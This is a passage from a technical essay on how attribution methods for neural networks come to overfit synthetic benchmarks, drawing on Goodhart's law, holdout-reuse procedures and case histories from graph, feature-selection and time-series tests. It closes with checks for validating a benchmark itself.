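Four methods are too few to show how common the problem is, and Nießl and colleagues note that their unfamiliarity with the methods could explain some of the losses. A method may also do worse on another design because its developers made it for different data. But the experiment supports their point that a design can be fitted to a method as easily as the reverse. A developer who drops an unfavourable condition after seeing the results has fitted the benchmark to the method, which can't be detected by looking for changes in the method's code.

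The outside benchmark must define importance the same way the method does. A method that correctly identifies what a model uses will fail a benchmark that counts suppressor variables as unimportant. The developer should choose the outside benchmark by its stated definition of importance, before running the method on it.

### Separating the sources of a gain

A developer can estimate how much of a gain comes from each kind of fit by changing one thing at a time. Suppose that a new method is compared with an older method that nobody has tuned on this benchmark:

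| Test | New method | Older method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and networks from development | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| New images and networks, same generator | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| The same, with settings fixed without masks | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Held-out generator | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Someone else's benchmark | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

In this invented example, new samples remove only 0.04 of the lead, the part due to luck. Tuning on masks accounts for another 0.04 and the generator's regularities for about 0.05. The last 0.02 may come from choices the developer made in both the method and the benchmark.

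The comparison needs the older method because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Nobody fitted that method to the original generator, yet its score falls by 0.06 on the held-out one, which suggests that the held-out generator is harder. The new method's score falls by 0.11, and only the extra 0.05 suggests that it fits the original generator. The 0.05 is an estimate, since a harder task can affect two methods differently for reasons unrelated to fit.

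### Goodhart's law

The general problem has a name, Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. For a benchmark, $M$ is the score, $G$ is the method's true quality, and $\xi$ includes both luck and fit. Someone who selects for a high $M$ gets some mixture of high $G$ and high $\xi$. The proportions depend mainly on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur.

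If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, selection still works. Measure both from their averages, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. Then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1 + \varepsilon^2},$$

so a higher score always means a higher expected quality. In the example with 50 variants, suppose that true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.02 around 0.70. Now $\varepsilon = 1$. The winner scores 0.764 on average and has a true quality of 0.732, so half of its apparent advantage is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign, because the goal keeps rising even though score and quality become almost uncorrelated among the very best candidates.

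When errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the highest scores come mostly from extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and goal can then become negative among the top candidates. By their rough rule, even if the overall correlation is 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. The relation between goal and error also matters. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur when the goal is low, and stronger selection pushes the expected goal to its minimum.

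The errors of an attribution benchmark probably include both kinds. Errors from luck are averaged over many images and several networks, so they should be roughly normal. Errors from fit to the generator may be rare but very large. Suppose that 99 variants in 100 have a true quality of about 0.70 and score about the same, while one in 100 mostly detects edges and scores 0.95 on this generator despite a true quality of 0.30. The developer always keeps the variant with the highest score.

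| Variants tried | Chance of choosing an edge detector | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.68 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.54 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.30 |

More searching makes the chosen method worse. Testing that method on more images wouldn't help, because it would score 0.95 again. The developer has to look at the maps, compare them with maps from control methods, or change the generator.

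The HotpotQA leaderboard, which ranks systems that answer questions and select supporting sentences as explanations, provides some evidence of Goodhart's law. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the output of ten of these systems. The leaderboard's scores correlated poorly with the ratings, and became less informative the more often researchers had used them. The answer key came from human annotators, so the poor correlation may partly reflect the difference between matching the annotators and being useful to readers.

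### Raising a score without changing the explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately raised two removal-based scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by exploiting the fact that a text with missing words is easy to tell from a normal one.

They trained a second network to tell apart original texts, texts reduced to the words that an attribution method had marked as important, and texts with those words removed. Then they wrapped it around the original classifier. The wrapper passed original texts to the classifier as usual. It set the confidence in the predicted class to 0 if the marked words were missing and to 1 if only the marked words were present.

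On a set of film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score for explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, without changing the predictions or explanations for the original reviews. It also raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method had scored without the wrapper.

This experiment concerns removal-based scores, not benchmarks with a known answer. The researchers also changed the model and kept the attribution method the same, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who only develops attribution methods could get such gains. It does show that these scores can depend almost entirely on how a model treats inputs that users never give it. Developers who also train the models should settle on them before comparing methods, because training a model differently could raise a removal-based score without changing the explanations.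 They should be similarly careful with ground truth that comes from removing features, which also depends on how the model responds to altered inputs.

### Why image classifiers are a hopeful counterexample

Fears about reusing test sets may be exaggerated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

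Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the rankings barely changed, and the gains of later classifiers were even larger on the new images. For CIFAR-10, the relationship was about

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%,$$

so an improvement from 90% to 95% on the old images meant one from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting their classifiers to the old test images, later gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

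To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ be the accuracies on the old and new test images, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ the accuracies on unlimited images from the same two sources. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

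The new test sets were too large for sampling error to explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers think accuracy fell mainly because the new images came from a slightly harder distribution. When they changed how they selected images from the same pool, average accuracy on ImageNet varied by 14 points, though all the labels were correct. They couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount.

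These results make luck less of a worry on attribution benchmarks. Most attribution methods have only a few settings, so they have less room to fit individual test images than a classifier with millions of weights. Unlike Recht and colleagues, a developer using a synthetic benchmark can also rerun the generator to get new test images from the same distribution and measure the adaptivity gap directly.

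Luck can still matter more for attribution methods than for the ImageNet classifiers, because their scores may differ by less than the uncertainty. The classifiers ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images, with an uncertainty of less than one point. Variants of an attribution method may differ by 0.01 when the standard error is 0.02, in which case their ranking could easily change on new samples.

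The results give little evidence about whether methods come to fit a generator's regularities. The new photographs came from the same sources as the old ones, so they were more like fresh samples from the same generator than samples from a held-out one. Any shortcut that worked on the old photographs, such as recognising an animal by its usual background, probably worked on the new ones too. The danger should be greater with a small synthetic generator, which may have only a dozen rules, because photographs vary far more. Most people also accept the labels on photographs, whereas the ground truth for an attribution can depend on a disputed definition. The fact that ImageNet's rankings held up therefore doesn't justify tuning on masks, or using a benchmark that shares the method's definition of importance.

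### Limiting what the test data reveal

Computer scientists have designed ways to reuse test data safely. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) first show that ordinary reuse can overstate a classifier's accuracy. They generated 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. Their simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and in a holdout set of 10,000 examples. With 500 selected features, the classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, because the analyst had used that set to choose the features.

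Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. In terms of attribution, it works as follows:

1. The developer submits a variant. The program computes its average score on the development data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, the program reports only the development score.
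3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with noise added, and subtracts 1 from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

A developer whose variants do equally well on both sets learns almost nothing about the holdout set, so its examples remain almost as useful as fresh ones. The number of questions the developer can safely ask about the holdout set can grow exponentially with its size, as long as few of them reveal a large difference between the two sets.

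The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed for machine-learning competitions, is simpler. It announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.02 and announced scores rounded to multiples of 0.02, a developer might see this:

| Variant | Actual score | Announced score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
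| 2 | 0.712 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.741 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.752 | 0.74 |

The developer never learns that the second variant scored slightly higher than the first, so they can't build on a difference that may be noise. With $n$ test examples and $k$ submissions, the error of the announced best score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On an ordinary leaderboard, someone who combines many random guesses that happened to score well can create an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with $k$.

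Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that doesn't require choosing a margin. It compares the new submission with the best one so far, example by example, and announces a new score only if the average improvement is larger than its standard error. This threshold is low, since a submission of equal quality would pass it about 15% of the time in a single comparison. Blum and Hardt add that researchers who look at a test set only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it. Recht and colleagues mention this practice as one possible reason why ImageNet's rankings stayed largely the same on a new test set.

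Both procedures assume that the test examples are independent draws from a single distribution. They therefore protect against a method scoring well by chance on particular examples, but not against it fitting regularities in the generator. The independence assumption is also a problem when the unit is a retrained network. For 50 variants fixed in advance, the standard bound requires about 1,500 independent units to ensure, with 95% probability, that every score is within 0.05 of its true value. It is easy to produce 1,500 images, but retraining 1,500 networks takes a lot of computation. The bound is cautious because it allows for scores that vary as widely as possible between 0 and 1.

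The Ladder is also weaker when many people share a test set. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Research groups that read each other's papers and test on the same fixed images may face a similar problem.

A developer with a private generator rarely needs either procedure for images, because generating new ones takes almost no effort. The procedures are more useful for a published test set that nobody can extend, or for a set of trained networks that took weeks to produce. Ignoring small improvements, as the Ladder does, takes no extra effort.

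### A development procedure

The following procedure combines these remedies. The numbers are only examples.

1. **Write down the test before developing the method.** Record the question that attributions should answer, the definition of ground truth, the scoring formula, the rival methods and the smallest gain that would matter, such as 0.03. Also record which conditions will count, so that nobody can drop the unfavourable ones later.
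2. **Split the generators, not only the images.** Use three generators for development. Ask a colleague to write two more with different shapes, positions and backgrounds, and to keep them private. Choose an outside benchmark that asks the same question.
3. **Split the networks too.** Train one group for finding faults and a second group for choosing between variants. Look at as many maps as you like from the first group, but read only average scores from the second, and keep a change only if it clearly beats the current version on the same networks.
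4. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** Allow 30 trials each, on the same networks and images, for the new method, its rivals and the control methods. Search the full range of values that each setting allows. Report the results with default settings as well, since those are what most users will get.
5. **Freeze everything.** Fix the code, the settings, the treatment of signs and colour channels, and any blur or threshold. If a setting has to adapt to new data, fix a rule for choosing it that doesn't use masks.
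6. **Run one final test.** Train new networks on the held-out generators, check them with paired inputs, and run all the methods once. Then run them on the outside benchmark. Report every result, along with the number of variants tried during development.

The number of networks needed in the final test depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.04 across networks, testing on 16 networks gives a standard error of 0.01 for the mean difference. A test of that size would usually detect a true gain of 0.03 but not one of 0.01.

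Equal numbers of trials don't make the comparison perfectly fair. A method with four settings has more ways to fit the tuning data than a method with one, but 30 trials also cover its possible combinations less thoroughly. Choe and colleagues discovered another problem after their paper was accepted. They had evaluated each network at the point in training where it located objects best, but that point often came early, when the scores fluctuated a lot. They concluded that the peak was noise, and now recommend using the network from the end of training.

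If the method fails the final test, the held-out generator is useful for finding out why and repairing the method. Once the developer uses it this way, it belongs to the development set, and the next final test needs a new generator.

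## What happened where many methods were developed on the same synthetic tests?

Researchers have tested one attribution method after another on the same few generators for graphs, feature selection and time series, and scores have risen. Rising scores can be a sign that a test is saturated or that methods are overfitted. A saturated test can't distinguish good methods because they all score near the maximum. Overfitted methods have scores that overstate how well they would do on other tests of the same question.

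Suppose a new method scores 0.99 on a synthetic test and an older one scores 0.95. A researcher can't tell from these scores alone whether the new method is better or just fitted to the test, but can check by running both on a harder generator that defines importance in the same way. If they then score 0.80 and 0.60, the old test was too easy to show most of the real difference between them. If both score 0.60, the new method's lead probably came from fitting the old test.

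### Houses and rings in graphs

A graph neural network (GNN) can classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network, by passing messages along the edges for a few rounds. Attribution methods for GNNs usually score the edges. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, so that the GNN keeps its prediction while using few edges.

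They tested this method on four artificial graphs, of which two became especially common:

- BA-Shapes starts with a random graph of 300 nodes and attaches 80 "houses" of five nodes each. The GNN has to tell whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses.
- Tree-Cycles attaches rings of six nodes to a binary tree. The GNN has to tell whether a node belongs to a ring.

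BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs, and Tree-Grid uses 3 × 3 grids instead of rings. In all four, the edges of the planted shape are the correct attribution. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average. However, Ying and colleagues had set its maximum explanation size to the size of the correct attribution, a number a user wouldn't know.

Luo, Cheng and colleagues introduced PGExplainer, which trains one network to explain all nodes, in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020). They reported gains of up to 13.0% on the same four tests. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compared both methods with a new one, RCExplainer. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

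| Method | Year | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 2019 | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |
| PGExplainer | 2020 | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.907 |
| RCExplainer | 2021 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.995 |

By this measure, the tests were saturated within two years, since no later method could gain more than 0.007 on any of them. Accuracy still had room to improve. On BA-Community, RCExplainer reached an accuracy of 0.916, below the 0.926 of the older PGM-Explainer.

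The ranking also depended on who ran the methods. In the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), GNNExplainer ranked first on BA-Community, where it trails PGExplainer by 0.109 in the table. PGExplainer fell short of its original results, as it had in a reproducibility study. Differences in the trained GNNs, the settings or the code could explain these discrepancies. Since another group's rerun can reverse a lead of 0.1, a lead of 0.01 on these tests means little.

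*GANExplainer* (2023), *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and *PAGE* (2024) all still evaluated new methods on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. GNNExplainer did poorly on Tree-Cycles in *GANExplainer*'s comparison, but that comparison measured accuracy for a fixed number of edges, so the result doesn't directly contradict the AUC of 0.948.

### Why a perfect score may be wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that these tests can't support a fair comparison. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections:

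- The GNN may choose one class by default and look for evidence only of the other. No planted shape then explains the default class.
- Part of a shape may be enough to identify it, so the GNN need not use the rest.
- A trivial scorer that marks the nearest nodes may do well without using the GNN.
- The GNN may be inaccurate or use something other than the planted shape, and the attribution method then gets the blame.

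Tree-Cycles illustrates the second objection. A ring node has two neighbours unless it joins the ring to the tree, while most tree nodes have one or three. A GNN can therefore classify most nodes correctly by counting neighbours.

The size of the graph can be used to estimate how accurate a GNN could be if it only counted each node's neighbours. Luo and colleagues list 871 nodes, which fits a tree of 511 nodes and 60 rings, although they describe 80 rings. Suppose a GNN assigns nodes with exactly two neighbours to a ring and all others to the tree. It would misclassify the 60 ring nodes that connect to the tree, about 30 leaves of the tree that have a ring attached, and the root. Ignoring any random extra edges, it would still be about 90% accurate. The GNN in *PAGE* was 97.1% accurate, so it must have used more than the number of neighbours for some nodes, but not necessarily the whole ring.

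If a GNN classifies a node in a six-edge ring using only the node's two neighbours, a correct attribution marks just the two edges to them. The benchmark penalises that attribution for leaving out the other four edges. A method that marks the whole ring gets a perfect score, even though the GNN ignores most of it. Developers who kept whatever raised the score may have produced methods that find complete shapes instead of what the GNN uses. This would be overfitting, and testing on a new graph with new rings wouldn't reveal it.

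Evidence also supports the objection about trivial scorers. *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic tests, while gradient-based methods did better on tasks with complex graph structure. Personalised PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk from the explained node visits them. It doesn't use the GNN, so it is effectively a control method, like the edge filters that did well on XAI-TRIS. Its success shows that a method can score well on these tests by favouring nodes near the explained one, but it doesn't show how much the other methods gained from this.

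### Replacement graphs

Faber and colleagues proposed three new tests, named infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. In the infection test, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the correct attribution is the path between them. The GNN needs the whole path to work out the distance, so this test largely avoids the problem with the rings.

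The new tests also showed that GNNExplainer failed to distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant edges. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) found that this happens because the method pushes an edge's weight to 1 if strengthening the edge always raises the output, and to 0 if strengthening it always lowers the output.

Suppose a GNN classifies a node as red because it has three red neighbours and one blue one, and ignores its white neighbour. The slope is 1 for each red edge, −1 for the blue edge and 0 for the white edge. GNNExplainer gives the red edges a weight of 1 and the blue edge 0. Because it also penalises large explanations, it gives the white edge 0 too, so the blue and white edges have the same weight even though their slopes differ. He et al. point out that GNNExplainer can still find the blue edge if the user asks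 it to explain the opposite class.

This fault could go unnoticed on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles because their ground truth has no category for evidence against a prediction. Making the house motifs in BA-Shapes more difficult wouldn't have added one.

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) built ShapeGGen, a generator with adjustable graph size, shapes and node features. Its standard graph has 13,150 nodes and 1,200 planted houses. A node's label depends on whether one or two houses include any of its immediate neighbours. The score is the intersection over union between the correct answer and the top quarter of the attribution. The table shows results for nodes, with two common kinds of GNN (GIN and GCN), and for edges.

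| Method | Nodes, GIN | Nodes, GCN | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.135 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.194 | – |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.152 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.165 | 0.117 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.383 | 0.271 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer had AUCs above 0.8 on all the older graphs, but here they each do worse than random scores in at least one column. SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, is clearly the best. The older methods may have overfitted to BA-Shapes, but these results alone don't establish that.

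However, Agarwal and colleagues changed the graph, the labels, the node features and the score at once. The new ground truth is also doubtful. It includes houses up to three steps away, although the label depends only on immediate neighbours, so a correct attribution can miss much of the ground truth. A house counts as in the neighbourhood if even one of its nodes is, which brings back the problem of redundant evidence. Four of the 11 node features also carry information about the label, so a GNN could partly ignore the houses.

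Random attribution scored twice as high with GIN as with GCN, even though neither it nor the ground truth depends on the GNN. The two comparisons must have differed in some other way.

Researchers could use a generator with adjustable settings to tell a saturated test from an overfitted method, by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the ranking of methods held. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this when they replaced houses with triangles. Explanations of the triangles scored 60% lower on a removal-based measure of unfaithfulness to the GNN. But the size of the shape may not be the only cause, because the triangle graph also has balanced classes, while the house graph has twice as many nodes in one class as in the other and node features that separate the classes less clearly.

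Results on other data are similarly hard to interpret. He and colleagues note that on some real datasets, existing methods struggled to beat randomly selected edges on a removal-based score. *GInX-Eval* (Amara and colleagues, 2023) also found that many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, did no better than random edges. It used both synthetic and molecular graphs, and included the planted answer as a control to check whether it was informative to the GNN. Because these studies changed the score as well as the data, we can't tell from them how much of the earlier success was overfitting.

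The newer benchmark in *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) has 50,000 small molecules and seven tasks. It evaluates molecules in which one part explains the label separately from those in which every part matters equally. AUC is meaningless for the second group because those molecules have no unimportant parts to rank below the important ones. Separating the two groups partly answers the objection about default classes, which the benchmarks with houses and rings don't address.

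### XOR, orange skin and the switch

The aim of feature selection is to pick the few features that matter for each input. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains two networks together. The selector picks a fixed number of features, and the predictor approximates the model's output from those features alone.

Several of their synthetic tests use ten independent, normally distributed features. In the XOR test, the odds of one class against the other are

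$$\exp(x_1 x_2),$$

so only the first two features matter. In the orange-skin test, the odds are

$$\exp(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2 - 4),$$

which separates points near the centre from those in a shell around it. In the switch test, one feature determines which of two groups of other features affects the label.

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) reused and extended these tests for INVASE, a related method that can pick a different number of features for each input. In their comparison, both L2X and INVASE selected exactly the right features on the XOR and orange-skin data, so those two tests were saturated almost immediately. The switch tests still left room for improvement.

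The simple tests were also poorly suited to testing the claim that a method adapts its choice of features to each input. In the XOR test, the correct answer is always the first two features, so a scorer that picks them without looking at the input gets every answer right. Only the switch tests require different answers for different inputs.

### A selector that gives away the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that methods that train the selector and predictor together have a serious fault, because the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of features.

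Suppose a selector may show a predictor one pixel of each photograph. It shows the top-left pixel if the photograph contains a cat and the top-right pixel if it contains a dog. The predictor learns this code and is always right, so the explanations score perfectly on the method's own measure, although neither pixel's value carries any information about cats or dogs.

The switch test shows how an average can hide the same fault. In one version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine the label when $x_{11}$ is negative, and $x_3$ to $x_6$ determine it otherwise. The correct selections are therefore $\{x_1, x_2, x_{11}\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4, x_5, x_6, x_{11}\}$. A selector can use $x_{11}$ to choose the other features but leave $x_{11}$ itself out, because the predictor can infer its sign from which features were selected.

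This selector misses the switch feature in every input. It still finds two of three relevant features in one half of the inputs and four of five in the other, so its true positive rate averages 73% with no false positives, which looks decent for a hard test. Jethani and colleagues showed that jointly trained methods can omit such features. A developer could have seen the omission by reporting how often the method selects each feature.

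Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor first, on randomly chosen subsets of features. The predictor learns what the values in any subset imply about the label, but it can't learn a code because the subsets are random. REAL-X then trains the selector, which has to pick features that are informative in themselves. Without $x_{11}$, the predictor has to average over both rules, so including the switch now improves its predictions. Jethani and colleagues also used a separately trained predictor of this kind, EVAL-X, to detect encoding in other methods.

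Encoding comes from the training objective, not from overfitting to the XOR or switch data. The objective rewards a code as much as a genuine explanation, so encoding can happen on any dataset. The perfect scores on XOR were real, but they couldn't show that the selector would avoid encoding on other datasets. None of these papers tested whether the small differences on the harder switch tasks would hold on a new generator with the same definition of importance, so it is unknown whether methods had also overfitted to those tasks.

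### Rare moments and hidden states

The time-series tests come from two sources. Ismail and colleagues' grids of 50 features by 50 time steps, described earlier, included layouts in which only a few features or a few time steps mattered. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted these as Rare-Feature and Rare-Time. They replaced the trained network with a formula that sums the squares of the relevant cells, so the cells it uses are known. Their method, Dynamask, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each cell.

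*What Went Wrong and When?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the State and Switch-Feature tests. In State, a hidden state that changes over time determines which feature sets the label. Switch-Feature builds on the same idea as the switch in L2X. In both tests, researchers explain a trained network, so the ground truth comes from the data.

On the two Rare tests, many methods, including Integrated Gradients, had almost perfect precision from the start, and methods came to compete on recall instead. ContraLSP, a method from 2024, came close to the maximum on both. Part of the rise in recall comes from how the papers measure it, so the tests may be less saturated than they look.

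They first scale attributions to lie between 0 and 1, then average the recall over all thresholds in that range. If every attribution is non-negative, this equals the average scaled attribution of the relevant cells. Suppose there are four relevant cells, with values 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. The model adds up their squares, so the contributions are 4, 1, 1 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero returns exactly these numbers, since

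$$x \int_0^1 2\alpha x \, d\alpha = x^2.$$

After scaling, the values for the four relevant cells are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.06, so the recall score is only 0.39. A mask with a 1 on each of these cells scores 1.00, even though the cells did not contribute equally.

The effect is larger with more cells. If 125 relevant values follow a normal distribution, the largest squared value is usually seven or eight times the average, so exact attributions score about 0.13. This is close to the published recall for Integrated Gradients on these tests. The newer methods' lead therefore mostly shows that they produce masks with values near 1, which the score rewards, and not that they find the relevant cells more reliably.

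The State test has a different problem. Its ground truth counts only the feature that sets the label, but the network has to infer the hidden state from the observed features to determine which feature that is. A method that correctly reports the evidence about the state therefore loses points, whereas the selector that hides the switch would do well.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, reported that the ranking changed when they used a different score, with ordinary Integrated Gradients beating the more recent methods. They argued that the usual removal-based scores remove many points at once, so positive and negative effects cancel out. If one point raises the output by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both changes nothing. Their score removes points in steps and adds up the absolute changes, which gives 4 in this example. Their own method, TIMING, adapts Integrated Gradients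 to account for the order of time steps.

The recent methods may have overfitted to the synthetic tests, but the change of score could also explain this result. The new score takes account of effects in both directions, while a mask only marks where the important cells are. A cleaner test would keep the formula and the score, change the background and layout, and compare the same methods with fixed settings. For the Rare tests, the score should also compare attributions with the exact squares.

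### Rebuilding the generator for every study

Outside this line of work, time-series researchers have often used separate synthetic tests. Baer cites eight studies from 2020 to 2025 that used synthetic data with known feature locations, and notes that each study currently uses its own generator. Separate generators make it harder for the whole field to fit its methods to one test, but scores from different papers can't be compared, and every new generator can contain new mistakes.

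His package, xaitimesynth, lets researchers share a short file that specifies the background, the planted patterns and their positions. They could use it to keep a definition of importance fixed while changing other properties, which researchers rarely did in the histories above. But if everyone copies the same example file, many methods could again be developed on the same test, as happened with BA-Shapes.

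Baer also warns that a generator may leave unintended clues outside the planted region. This could happen in his own example, where one class has a single pulse and the other has a wave, both in Gaussian noise, and the program standardises the series to mean 0 and variance 1. If it standardises each series separately, it subtracts the average height of the pulse from the whole series, including the background. The wave averages zero over full cycles, so its background doesn't shift.

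For a pulse with a height of 3 and a standard deviation of 5 time steps, in a series of 100 steps, the background average drops to about −0.29, while in the other class it stays near 0. These averages vary by chance by only about 0.05, so a network could classify almost every series without using the planted pattern. A correct attribution would then fall outside the region the benchmark counts as correct. Standardising the whole dataset with a single mean and variance would remove this particular clue.

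## How should the benchmark itself be validated?

The designer of a benchmark should test it before using it to judge attribution methods. Suppose that paired inputs have already confirmed which features the network responds to. Five checks remain:

1. The true attribution gets the top score.
2. Control methods get low scores.
3. An attribution that the designer damages on purpose loses points in proportion to the damage.
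4. The ranking of methods stays the same with new random seeds, retrained networks and small changes to the generator.
5. The tasks include every kind of failure that the designer claims to detect.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows two terms that psychologists use when checking aptitude tests. A score is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its designers intended. A valid score has to be reliable, but a reliable one may consistently measure the wrong thing. Tomsett and colleagues could only test the reliability of removal-based scores, because they had no true attributions for their network. The designer of a synthetic benchmark has true attributions and can test validity too.

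### Scoring the answer key

The designer starts by giving the answer key to the scoring program, as if an attribution method had produced it. This can go wrong when the key and the score use different units. Infidelity, one of the scores that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine, is a good example:

$$\text{infidelity} = E_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

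Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a random change to the input. Lower infidelity is better. In the loan model, $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 0x_3$, an applicant with $x = (4, 1, 5)$ has correct contributions of (12, 2, 0) relative to a zero reference. If $I$ lowers one randomly chosen feature by 1, the output drops by 3, 2 or 0, but the contributions imply drops of 12, 2 or 0, so their infidelity is $81/3 = 27$. An attribution of zero for every feature does better, at $13/3 \approx 4.3$, and the slopes (3, 2, 0) score 0. With small changes like these, infidelity favors slopes, so it doesn't suit a benchmark whose answer key lists contributions.

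Ideally, the true attribution is also alone at the top. Schuff and colleagues added five artificial systems to the ten real ones in their study of the HotpotQA leaderboard, combining correct or random answers with correct, random or indiscriminate supporting sentences. One score in the study measures how closely an answer and its explanation are connected:

$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O},$$

where $A$ is the total number of answers, $I$ the number inside the selected sentences and $O$ the number outside them. A system that selects every sentence in the text has $I = A$ and $O = 0$, so it gets a perfect 1 without having explained anything. A designer who tested only the correct sentences would not notice this.

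### Controls and the randomisation test

Control methods show how high a score can get without any information about what the network learned. Random values are the easiest control to beat. Edge filters are harder to beat, as the XAI-TRIS results showed. A third control is a real attribution method applied to a network with random weights.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods, not benchmarks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method describes what a network has learned, its map should change a lot in both tests.

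Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still resembled the originals in absolute value, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the outline of a bird in the image can remain visible whatever the weights are.

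Researchers still use the test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps highlight what the model really sees. But Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise passes the test with the best scores. One of the usual measures is structural similarity, which for two maps $A$ and $B$ with the same average is

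$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C = 0.01$, maps with a covariance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.50. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0 and a similarity of 0.005, which looks like an excellent result.

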